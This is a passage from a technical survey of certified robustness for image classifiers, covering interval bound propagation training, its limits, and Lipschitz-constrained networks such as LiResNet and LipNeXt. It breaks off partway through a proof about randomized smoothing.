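At larger radii, an ordinary network often has little robustness to prove. Gowal and colleagues' ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier misclassified 87% of test images under attack with changes of up to 2/255, so no sound method could have certified those images. But IBP also fails where the true range of outputs is narrow. Krukowski and colleagues bounded the class probabilities of ordinarily trained networks at points near the boundary between classes. Even for moderate perturbations, IBP often returned the interval from 0 to 1,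 which holds for any probability, while affine arithmetic, a zonotope method, still gave informative bounds. IBP is fast on an ordinarily trained deep network, but at the radii used in robustness benchmarks it almost never returns a certificate.

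## Training a network against a provable bound

Certified training adjusts a network's weights so that a method such as IBP can certify the network. Like adversarial training, it aims to minimise the worst loss in the permitted box around each training image, averaged over the images. But it replaces that worst loss with a provable upper bound, whereas adversarial training uses the loss that an attack finds.

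The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for two classes equals ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin of the true class over the other. Suppose the smallest margin in the box is 0.5. An attack finds only a point with a margin of 1, and IBP proves only that the margin is at least −1.

| Source of the estimate | Lowest margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1 | 0.31 |
| True worst case | 0.5 | 0.47 |
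| IBP | −1 | 1.31 |

Adversarial training may lower the attack's loss of 0.31 without lowering the true maximum of 0.47. The IBP bound is never below the true maximum, so if certified training lowers the bound far enough from 1.31, the true maximum must fall too. Once the bound is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the network predicts the true class everywhere in the box, regardless of the number of classes, and the image is certified.

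Gowal and colleagues give an example of an attack missing the worst case. They ran projected gradient descent on a handwritten 8 for 200 steps from each of ten random starts, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, and the network still classified it as an 8. An exact verifier then found a change within the same limit that made the network classify it as a 2.

Even a network that resists attacks well can be very hard to certify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) adversarially trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 88.67% on clean images and 72.41% under AutoAttack with changes of up to 2/255. They then ran the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN on ten images for up to 1,000 seconds each, and it proved none of them robust. Ten images are too few to measure a rate, but the verifier produced no proofs in any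 of their five settings. Certified training gave the same architecture a certified accuracy of 65.08% but lowered its clean accuracy to 79.21%.

### IBP training

To turn IBP into a loss, Gowal and colleagues give the true class its lowest possible score and every other class its highest possible score. They then minimise

κ × loss(ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) × loss(worst-case scores),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. The interval calculation consists of matrix products, absolute values and ReLUs, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to narrow the intervals in the same way that it adjusts them to fit the labels.

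Training on the full box from the start works badly. In an untrained network the intervals can widen a thousandfold or more, so the loss mostly reflects their width. The easiest way to reduce the loss is to shrink the weights, which also shrinks the differences between the class scores. Gowal and colleagues therefore begin with ordinary training (ε = 0 and κ = 1), then slowly raise ε to its target and lower κ to ½. The gradual increase in ε was necessary in their experiments. They also found that training with a larger ε than the one used in testing could help, and their best MNIST network for changes of up to 0.3 was trained with ε = 0.4.

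According to Kaulen and colleagues, this increase originally took hundreds of passes through the training data. Extra regularisation and the smaller starting weights proposed by Shi and colleagues later shortened it.

The bounds become much tighter during training. For the CIFAR-10 network trained for changes of up to 8/255, IBP alone gave an upper bound of 68.44% on the error rate, and an exact solver with a ten-minute limit per image lowered this only to 67.96%. At 2/255, the solver made a larger difference, lowering the bound from 55.88% to 49.98%.

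These were strong results in 2019. The best earlier bound on the CIFAR-10 error rate at 8/255 was 78.22%, and the bound for MNIST at 0.3 fell from 19.32% to 8.05%. Training the small digit classifier with IBP also took less than half as long as adversarial training with seven attack steps.

Gowal and colleagues also trained the first network with a meaningful certificate on ImageNet, using all thousand classes but shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels. For changes of up to 1/255, they obtained these error rates:

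| Training | Clean images | Under attack | Proved upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.84% | 100.00% | none |
| Adversarial | 51.52% | 70.03% | none |
| IBP | 84.04% | 90.88% | 93.87% |

The IBP network's certified accuracy was thus 6.13%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Training for this guarantee reduced clean accuracy by more than two thirds relative to the ordinary network. The IBP network was also less accurate under attack than the adversarially trained network, which had no guarantee.

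### Why looser bounds train better

Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter relaxations gave worse results in training, even though they penalise the network less for errors that exist only in the bound. They trained the same convolutional MNIST network with each of five relaxations, allowing changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and used the same relaxation for the final certificates. They measured tightness on an ordinarily trained network, using the score from the previous section.

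| Relaxation | Tightness score | Certified accuracy after training | Continuous | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | yes | yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | no | no |
| Zonotope | 3.00 | 69.8% | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | no | no |

hBox keeps exact formulas for neurons that are always on or always off, and uses the IBP range for the undecided ones. CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the hidden layers and CROWN for the final bound. Across six combinations of dataset and network, IBP came first in five. The exception was a network for pictures of clothing, where CROWN-IBP won by 41.1% to 40.4%.

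In these results, gradient descent must be finding worse weights when it uses the tighter bound. hBox is provably at least as tight as IBP on every network, so it can certify every image that IBP certifies. If training always found the best weights, hBox would therefore do at least as well as IBP.

Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the loss. One is discontinuity, which can be seen in a network with a single adjustable weight w. Let the output be relu(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1. For w between −1 and 1, the lowest output is 1, and IBP computes it exactly. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a line, and it switches to a different line at w = 0. Its lower bound is 1 for w ≤ 0 but equals w just above 0, so it drops from 1 to 0 there. The bound is flat for w below 0, so its gradient does not indicate the drop ahead. A large network has many such jumps, because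 any neuron whose input can be either positive or negative can cause one.

The other property is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. The IBP bounds are piecewise linear in the first-layer weights. The zonotope and CROWN bounds contain the slope u/(u − l), where l and u depend on the weights, and later layers combine many such fractions. The result is a ratio of polynomials whose degree, in the worst case, reaches 60,000 for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

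The five relaxations differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't separate these causes. Jovanović and colleagues isolated the effect of discontinuity better in a further experiment, where they loosened IBP by adding up to 2 to each end of the interval before every ReLU. When they always added the full 2, the MNIST network reached a certified accuracy of 73.4%. They then made the added amount rise from 0 to 2 and jump back to 0 repeatedly as the end of the interval moved. This made the bounds tighter but discontinuous. With one jump per unit, certified accuracy rose to 78.3%. With 300 jumps per unit it fell to 24.9%, and with 1,000 it fell to 11.3%, which is close to guessing. The benefit of tighter bounds outweighed the harm from discontinuity when there were few jumps, but not when there were many.

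The researchers also tried to repair the tight relaxations. Removing the jumps from CROWN, for example, made it much looser. None of the modified relaxations beat IBP.

### Smoothing the loss

Another approach keeps the relaxation unchanged and smooths the loss. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) proposes replacing the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over nearby settings, drawn from a Gaussian distribution. In the CROWN example above, averaging with a standard deviation of 0.1 turns the sudden drop into a slope. The averaged bound is 0.98 at w = −0.2, 0.85 at w = −0.1 and 0.54 at w = 0, so the gradient pushes w away from the drop before w reaches it.

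The work tests two ways of doing this, PGPE and RGS. PGPE needs only values of the loss, so it can even use relaxations that have no gradient. RGS uses gradients and is much more efficient. With tight relaxations, these methods beat the best earlier ones on the same architecture in many settings, which supports the view that optimisation causes much of the paradox.

Loss smoothing adds noise to the weights during training and produces an ordinary network, which still needs a certificate from a verifier. Randomized smoothing, despite the similar name, adds noise to the input when the classifier is in use, and its certificate applies to the majority vote over the noisy inputs.

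### Why tight intervals cost accuracy

IBP training makes the intervals tight, but only some networks have tight intervals. Mao and colleagues worked out the condition under which IBP is exact for a network with two linear layers. Each input affects each output through every hidden neuron, and each of these paths contributes the product of its two weights. IBP is exact if, for each input and output, the contributions of all the paths between them have the same sign. If the signs differ, the contributions partly cancel in the real network but not in the intervals.

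This condition greatly restricts what the network can compute. Suppose no weight is zero, and take any two inputs and two outputs. The sign of each input's effect on each output is the product of a first-layer sign and a second-layer sign. In the product of all four effects, each of these signs appears twice, so the result is positive. The signs of any three effects therefore determine the sign of the fourth. For a network with d inputs and d outputs, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are free, which is 19 out of 100 when d is 10.

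Such a network can't compute both a + b and a − b with exact intervals, because three of the effects are positive and one is negative. Setting weights to zero so that one hidden neuron carries only a and another only b makes both intervals exact, because no paths are left to cancel. But each hidden neuron then computes less, so the network needs more of them.

Mao and colleagues measured the effect on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network, using their ratio of the tightest possible interval to the IBP interval. The table includes two methods that use little or no IBP, with accuracies from earlier publications. SABR, which mixes IBP with attacks, is explained below.

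| Training, with radius | Tightness | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLT (no IBP), 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R (weak IBP term), 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR, 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP, 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| COLT (no IBP), 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R (weak IBP term), 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR, 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
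| IBP, 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At both radii, clean accuracy falls as tightness rises. At 2/255 the tightest network also has the lowest certified accuracy, so IBP training restricts the network more than certification requires. At 8/255 the tighter networks have higher certified accuracy, because with larger boxes the loose bounds too often fail to prove robustness.

The restriction also limits the benefit of depth. Adding layers normally lets a network fit its training data more closely, but when Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers and then fell. Overfitting can't explain the drop, because the networks had trained on these images. Wider layers helped, but the gains on test images were small. Doubling the width of a seven-layer network raised its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from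 55.85% to 56.18%.

### Combining bounds with attacks

Newer methods reduce the restriction by combining IBP with an attack. SABR, which Mark Niklas Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, first runs an attack to find a point with high loss in the permitted box. It then takes a smaller box around that point, still inside the original, and propagates it through the network. If the smaller box has 0.4 times the original half-width, a radius of 2/255 becomes 0.8/255. The intervals start narrower, so training has to tighten them less.

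MTL-IBP, by Alessandro De Palma and colleagues, instead combines the losses directly:

α × IBP loss + (1 − α) × attack loss.

This is IBP training when α = 1 and adversarial training when α = 0. Melis and colleagues use the same mixture but change the attack part: they train their network to give an attacked image the class probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" network gives the clean version.

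None of these losses is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. SABR bounds the loss over only a small part of the permitted box, and the attack loss in a mixture may be lower than the worst-case loss. A small training loss therefore no longer certifies even the training images. A verifier, usually an exact one, must prove robustness after training, and its proofs are sound however the network was trained.

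Only a little IBP is needed. Melis and colleagues varied the IBP weight α between 0.0005 and 0.05 on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. As α fell, clean accuracy rose, and at first certified accuracy rose too. Below a certain point, the verifier could prove much less, and certified accuracy dropped sharply.

### Limits on what certifiable networks can compute

The loss of accuracy could come from the training methods, or accurate networks with good interval bounds might not exist. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2020 theorem that counts against the second explanation. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any error η > 0, there is a ReLU network whose IBP interval for every box in the region matches the function's true range on that box to within η at each end.

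*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves a result that seems to contradict this. The dataset has three points on a line, with −2 and 2 labelled negative and 0 labelled positive. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier could be robust at each of them for every radius below 1. Mirman and colleagues call a network completely provable if IBP certifies all three points at every such radius, and they show that no ReLU network is completely provable.

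The proof goes as follows:

1. A completely provable network must have a positive output between −1 and 1 and a negative output just outside. Since the output is continuous, it must be 0 at both −1 and 1.
2. Whenever a ReLU network has the same output at two points, there is an interval strictly between them for which the IBP output range includes that value. Mirman and colleagues prove this by going through the operations that make up a network.
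3. Some interval strictly inside (−1, 1) therefore has an IBP range that includes 0. IBP can't certify the point 0 at a radius that covers this interval, although the radius is below 1.

The theorems are compatible because complete provability allows no approximation error. The function 1 − |x| has the right sign at all three points and never falls below 0.01 within 0.99 of the point 0. The approximation theorem guarantees a network whose IBP bounds are within 0.005 of this function's true range, so its lower bound there is at least 0.005, and IBP certifies the point at radius 0.99. The same argument works for the other two points. A radius of 0.999 needs a smaller error and perhaps a different network, but no single network works for every radius up to 1.

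Mirman and colleagues' result is weak evidence for their claim that it explains the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy, because benchmarks fix one radius in advance and a network only has to certify that one. Their result for networks with one hidden layer is more restrictive. If nine or more points with alternating labels lie 2 apart on a line, IBP cannot certify any such network within a radius of 0.5 around every point, even though one exists that is truly robust there. More layers remove this limit.

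Tighter relaxations also have limits. Baader and colleagues showed that the triangle relaxation cannot give the exact range on every box for any finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y). The obvious network is y + relu(x − y). When x and y lie between 0 and 1, the triangle allows relu(x − y) to be as large as (x − y + 1)/2, which gives an upper bound of 1.5 at x = y = 1. The true maximum is 1. Again, the theorem rules out exact bounds but not close ones. For functions of one input, the triangle can be exact for every convex piecewise linear function, including |x|, for which IBP cannot be exact.

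So no theorem here limits certified accuracy for images. But the approximation theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists, not that gradient descent will find it or that it will be small enough to use.

### Certified training in 2026

Kaulen and colleagues compared the main methods on CNN7, the seven-layer convolutional network that most work in the field uses. They trained 300 configurations for each method and benchmark and checked the best ones with alpha-beta-CROWN. They list two configurations per method for comparison with earlier work, and the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

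| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| SABR | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

CROWN-IBP here moves from CROWN-IBP bounds towards plain IBP bounds during training, which avoids some of the problems that Jovanović and colleagues found.

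At the small radii, SABR and MTL-IBP are clearly better than IBP. At 8/255, the certified accuracies of all four methods are within one percentage point, and the oldest method is marginally ahead. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. In 2019, the networks of Gowal and colleagues had certified accuracies of about 50% at 2/255 and 32% at 8/255. The best ReLU networks of Melis and colleagues reach 65.08% and 35.84%, a gain of about 15 points at the smaller radius but only about four at the larger.

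Careful tuning accounts for some of the recent gains. It raised CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy at a perturbation radius of 2/255 to nearly six points above the best published results. On Tiny ImageNet, the tuned MTL-IBP network beats the 28.19% certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues report for their newer method.

All these figures are probably too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to make their results comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. Every method did worse at 2/255, and nearly all the results were worse at 8/255. Training on fewer images may explain part of the drop.

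The robust accuracy that certified training can prove remains far below what adversarial training achieves against attacks. At 8/255, the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison withstands AutoAttack on about twice the share of CIFAR-10 images that can be certified for any network in the table, and nobody has proved robustness close to that figure. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, SortNet has the highest certified accuracy at this radius, 40.39%. Its layers are designed to limit how fast its output can change.

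## Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

SortNet belongs to a family of networks with a built-in bound on their Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. With such a bound, a certified radius can be computed from a single run of the network on an image. SortNet's bound uses the l-infinity norm, but most networks of this kind use the l2 norm, as does the rest of this section.

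### From margin to radius

Let F(x) be the vector of class scores, and suppose its Lipschitz constant is at most L. A perturbation δ then changes the score vector by some v with ‖v‖ ≤ L‖δ‖. The margin of the predicted class A over another class j changes by v_A − v_j. This is the dot product of v with a vector that has 1 in position A, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the margin changes by at most √2 L‖δ‖. If m is the margin over the runner-up, the label cannot change within a distance of

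m / (√2 L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used this radius both to certify networks and to train them.

Suppose a network with L = 1 gives its top two classes scores of 1.9 and 1.2. The margin is 0.7, so the certified radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.495. The smallest change to the scores that closes the gap lowers the first by 0.35 and raises the second by 0.35, a change of length 0.495. The input perturbation must be at least that long, because the network cannot amplify it.

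A large margin doesn't show robustness unless L is also known. Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten, so the radius doesn't change. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

### Why the bound is useless on an ordinary network

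*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that when one function feeds into another, the Lipschitz constant of the combination is at most the product of their constants. The constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The constant of a ReLU is 1. The product of the spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on L for the whole network.

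This product equals the network's true constant only if each layer stretches most in the direction in which the previous layer's output was stretched most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. For ten such pairs, the product is about a million and the true constant is still 1.

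AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, has a product bound of 3.62 × 10⁷, according to *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018). With that bound, a margin of 10 would give a certified radius of about 0.0000002. The true constant is probably far lower, but computing it exactly is NP-hard. On a small ordinary network, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that the product was about 40 times the true constant. Using one constant for all inputs instead of a separate one near each image loosened the bound by only a further factor of about 1.13, so nearly all of the looseness in L came from multiplying the layers' constants.

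The gap between upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant L also grows during training. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023), the upper bound for ordinary 50-layer ImageNet networks rose much faster than the lower bound, with fitted slopes of 7.32 and 0.49 on logarithmic axes. Better estimates of L can reduce the gap, but they can't make a network robust if small changes to its input change its answer.

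### Orthogonal layers

A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity matrix. It then preserves the length of every vector, because

‖Wv‖² = vᵀWᵀWv = vᵀv = ‖v‖².

An orthogonal matrix stretches all directions equally, so the mismatch between layers disappears. A stack of orthogonal matrices has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, which equals the product of the layers' constants. The 45-degree rotations that made the IBP box 32 times too wide after ten layers are orthogonal, so this method bounds them with no loss.

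A ReLU between the matrices never increases a distance, but it erases all differences among negative numbers. The network's output then changes more slowly than the bound allows, which makes the certificates too small. Designers often replace ReLU with the absolute value or with MinMax, which sorts pairs of numbers. Both keep the length of the vector they act on.

Ordinary gradient descent does not keep a weight matrix W orthogonal. Adding a penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity helps, but usually leaves W only close to orthogonal. Training can instead adjust an unconstrained matrix θ and compute an orthogonal W from it, for example as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. This makes W exactly orthogonal but requires recomputing it throughout training. Orthogonality is even harder to enforce for convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image.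 Several methods enforce it with Fourier transforms, which take a lot of memory on large images.

A bound of 1 is not enough for useful certificates, because the margins may be tiny. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore add √2 Lε to the score of every wrong class before computing the loss, where ε is the radius they want to certify. The loss becomes small only if the true class's score exceeds every other score by more than that amount. This is certified training with a Lipschitz bound in place of IBP. If ε is very large, the network can do no better than give every image the same scores.

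### The price of not amplifying differences

With L = 1, the network cannot amplify any difference between inputs, including the small ones that separate classes. Suppose a cat image and a dog image are 0.4 apart. The cat score minus the dog score can change by at most √2 × 0.4 ≈ 0.57 between the images. At best, the network classifies both correctly with margins of about 0.28. Softmax then gives each correct answer a probability of only 57%, while an ordinary network could easily have a margin of 10 and a probability above 99.99%.

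The network can still get both images right, since the label depends only on the order of the scores. But the loss remains high on such pairs, and training may give up accuracy on them to gain larger margins elsewhere. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *LiST* that a network with a low enough Lipschitz constant cannot fit sharp changes in the probability of a class. In one of their experiments, a network trained with L = 1 was much less accurate than one trained with L = 32.

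Some of this restriction comes from robustness itself. If a classifier labels the two images correctly, its robust radii around them can't add up to more than 0.4. But a built-in bound restricts the network further, because it limits every layer at every possible input, even those far from any real image.

More parameters may help. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) cites a theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke that a smooth fit needs about d times as many parameters as a fit that need not be smooth, where d is the number of input values. Until recently, however, making Lipschitz networks larger helped little.

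### From small networks to ImageNet

Hu, Zou and colleagues found one reason for this in residual blocks, which make very deep networks easier to train by adding a layer's input x back to its output g(x). If g has Lipschitz constant K, the usual bound for the block x + g(x) is 1 + K, but this is tight only if g's largest change points in the same direction as the change in x. Their network, LiResNet, makes g linear and applies the nonlinear step after the addition. The sum is then a single linear map, whose spectral norm is easy to estimate.

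This allowed the network to benefit from depth. On CIFAR-10, increasing LiResNet from 6 to 18 blocks raised its certified accuracy from 65.5% to 66.6% at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. The certified accuracy of an otherwise similar convolutional network fell from 64.0% to 59.2% when it went from 6 to 12 blocks, and the network failed to train with 18.

LiResNet was also the first network with a deterministic l2 certificate on full-resolution ImageNet. (The IBP network of Gowal and colleagues was certified in the l-infinity norm, on images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.) LiResNet's clean accuracy was 45.6%, and its certified accuracy at radius 36/255 was 35.0%. Certifying all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute.

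The table shows how results on CIFAR-10 have developed, without extra training images.

| Network | How it limits its layers | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | orthogonal matrices from a formula | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL (2022) | rescaled, nearly orthogonal matrices | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| LiResNet (2023) | penalty on the estimated constant | 81.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% |
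| BRONet (2025) | orthogonal matrices built from reflections | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | orthogonal training steps | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |

AOL is still the best at the largest radius, but it has the lowest clean accuracy.

### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach to one to two billion parameters, more than ten times the size of earlier ImageNet networks of this kind. It did so mainly by changing how training updates the matrices and by replacing convolutions.

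An ordinary training step adds a small matrix to the weights, which destroys their orthogonality. LipNeXt instead multiplies the weights by exp(A), where A is a small matrix with Aᵀ = −A. exp(A) is always a rotation matrix, and multiplying an orthogonal matrix by a rotation matrix gives another orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions, for example, if A has rows (0, −t) and (t, 0), then exp(A) is a rotation by the angle t.

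Computing a matrix exponential exactly takes too long, but the steps are small. When A is small enough, LipNeXt uses

exp(A) ≈ I + A + A²/2,

and it adds further terms for larger steps. The small errors accumulate, so once per pass through the training data it replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

The network also needs to combine information from different parts of an image, which convolutions normally do. But Hu and colleagues state a theorem that a single-channel convolution, with the image's edges joined so that it wraps around, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign, so it can't combine information from different pixels.

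The printed proof has a gap, because the conditions it derives also allow weights of 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3. Those weights preserve distances on an image only three pixels wide. For images much larger than the set of weights, the theorem follows from a simpler argument. To preserve distances, the set of weights must have a dot product of zero with every shifted copy of itself. If two or more weights were nonzero, some shift would make the copy's first nonzero weight overlap the original's last one, with no other nonzero weights overlapping. The dot product would then be the product of those two weights, which is not zero.

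LipNeXt therefore uses shifts directly. In each block, an orthogonal matrix mixes the channels, and the network shifts a quarter of them by one position, a sixteenth in each of four directions. The other three quarters stay in place. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2% without shifts, and to 79.0% when the network shifted every channel.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii in the table. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

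| Network | Parameters | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | under 100 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% / 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

At radius 1, the largest LipNeXt has about eight points more certified accuracy than LiResNet and more than twice the clean accuracy. Its lead at radius 36/255 is much smaller. BRONet comes within half a point of LipNeXt there with less than a twentieth of the parameters, although BRONet also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

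Hu and colleagues studied the effect of network size, using 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and a radius of 1. Every network in the first table has 32 layers, and each has about twice as many parameters as the one in the row above.

| Width | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |

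Each doubling adds between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth at a fixed width of 2,048 stops helping after about 64 layers:

| Depth | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| 16 | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| 32 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 64 | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 128 | 47.5% | 26.8% |

With the total held at one billion parameters, 32 layers worked best:

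| Depth and width | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8,192 | 49.5% | 28.6% |
| 16 and 5,792 | 50.4% | 29.2% |
| 32 and 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| 64 and 2,896 | 51.2% | 29.6% |
| 128 and 2,048 | 50.1% | 28.9% |

On small datasets, adding parameters without adding data can lower certified accuracy. As LipNeXt grew on CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy kept rising but its certified accuracy began to fall, a sign of overfitting. Adding generated images to the training data solved this, and a network with 512 million parameters then reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255.

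### Whether the bound can be trusted

The certificate divides by L, so underestimating L makes the certified radius too large. Power iteration, the usual algorithm for computing spectral norms, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early can cause this error. Brau and colleagues describe flawed code that certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks within that distance often succeeded. Algorithms that approach the norm from above avoid this problem.

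Rounding can also break a certificate. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic, although nearly all networks run with rounded numbers. For normally trained networks, he found false certificates only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. But someone who controls the weights can make the errors much larger. Murray added huge offsets to one layer of a CIFAR-10 network and cancelled them in the next, which left the exact calculation almost unchanged. An attack then disproved 370 certificates, 7.9% of the total, at the standard radius. Murray's own certifier accounts for rounding and rejects all of these false certificates. LipNeXt trains in low precision with approximately orthogonal updates, so its guarantee also depends on how close its final matrices are to orthogonal.

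### What has changed since 2019

When Cohen and colleagues introduced their smoothing guarantee in 2019, they wrote that no other certified defence had been shown to be feasible on ImageNet. LiResNet changed this at full resolution in 2023, and LipNeXt has since extended the result to much larger networks. Cohen and colleagues also described global Lipschitz bounds as very loose on expressive networks. This is still true of ordinary networks, but orthogonal layers remove much of the looseness by design. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the two leading approaches to l2 robustness.

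Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound still lose accuracy. The largest LipNeXt misclassifies 59% of clean ImageNet images when trained for radius 1, and its certified accuracy of 22.4% is well below the 37% that smoothing reached in 2019. A radius of 1 is also small if an attacker spreads the change evenly. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so an l2 length of 1 allows each to change by only about two thirds of a brightness step. The method also doesn't work for arbitrary networks. Standard attention layers, which transformers rely on, have no finite Lipschitz constant, and an existing classifier usually has to be redesigned and retrained to get a useful bound. Randomized smoothing averages a network's predictions over noise, which limits how fast the class probabilities can change without constraining the network's layers.

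## The lower bound on the smoothed classifier's radius

Randomized smoothing starts with a base classifier f, usually an ordinary deep network, and builds a smoothed classifier g from it. The answer of g at an input x is the class that f returns most often on copies of x with random noise added:

g(x) = the class c with the largest value of P(f(x + ε) = c).

Here ε is a vector of independent random numbers, one for each input value, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The noise level σ is the same for every input.

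Suppose f returns "cat" on 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph, "dog" on 7% and "fox" on 3%. Then g labels the photograph "cat". This label does not depend on what f returns for the clean photograph, so g can return "cat" even if f returns "dog" there.

### The theorem

Let A be the class that wins the vote at x, let p_A be its share of the noisy copies, and let p_B be the share of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns A at every point whose l2 distance from x is less than

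R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. The inverse normal function, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ(1) is about 0.84, so Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. The identities Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p) are useful below.

If only p_A is known, the runner-up's share can be as large as 1 − p_A. Putting this into the formula gives the simpler radius

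R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A),

which is positive when p_A is above one half. The theorem remains true if a lower bound replaces p_A and an upper bound replaces p_B. This matters in practice, because for a deep network one can only estimate the shares by sampling.

The theorem places no conditions on f, which may be a network of any depth, a decision tree or a program that gives random answers. The proof uses only how often f returns each class, whereas interval and Lipschitz bounds depend on what happens inside f.

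### Proof for two classes

The output of g at x depends on how f classifies noisy points drawn from a distribution centred on x. For a fixed perturbation δ, the output of g at x + δ depends on how f classifies points drawn from the same distribution shifted by δ. We know that f returns A with probability p_A on points from the first distribution, and we want to show that it returns A with probability greater than 1/2 on points from the second.

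Many different functions f have the same p_A, so the proof uses the worst case, the f for which A loses the most votes when the cloud moves. Let S be the set of points where f returns A. In the worst case, S has the least probability in the second cloud of all sets with probability p_A in the first.

At a point z, the density of the second cloud divided by the density of the first is

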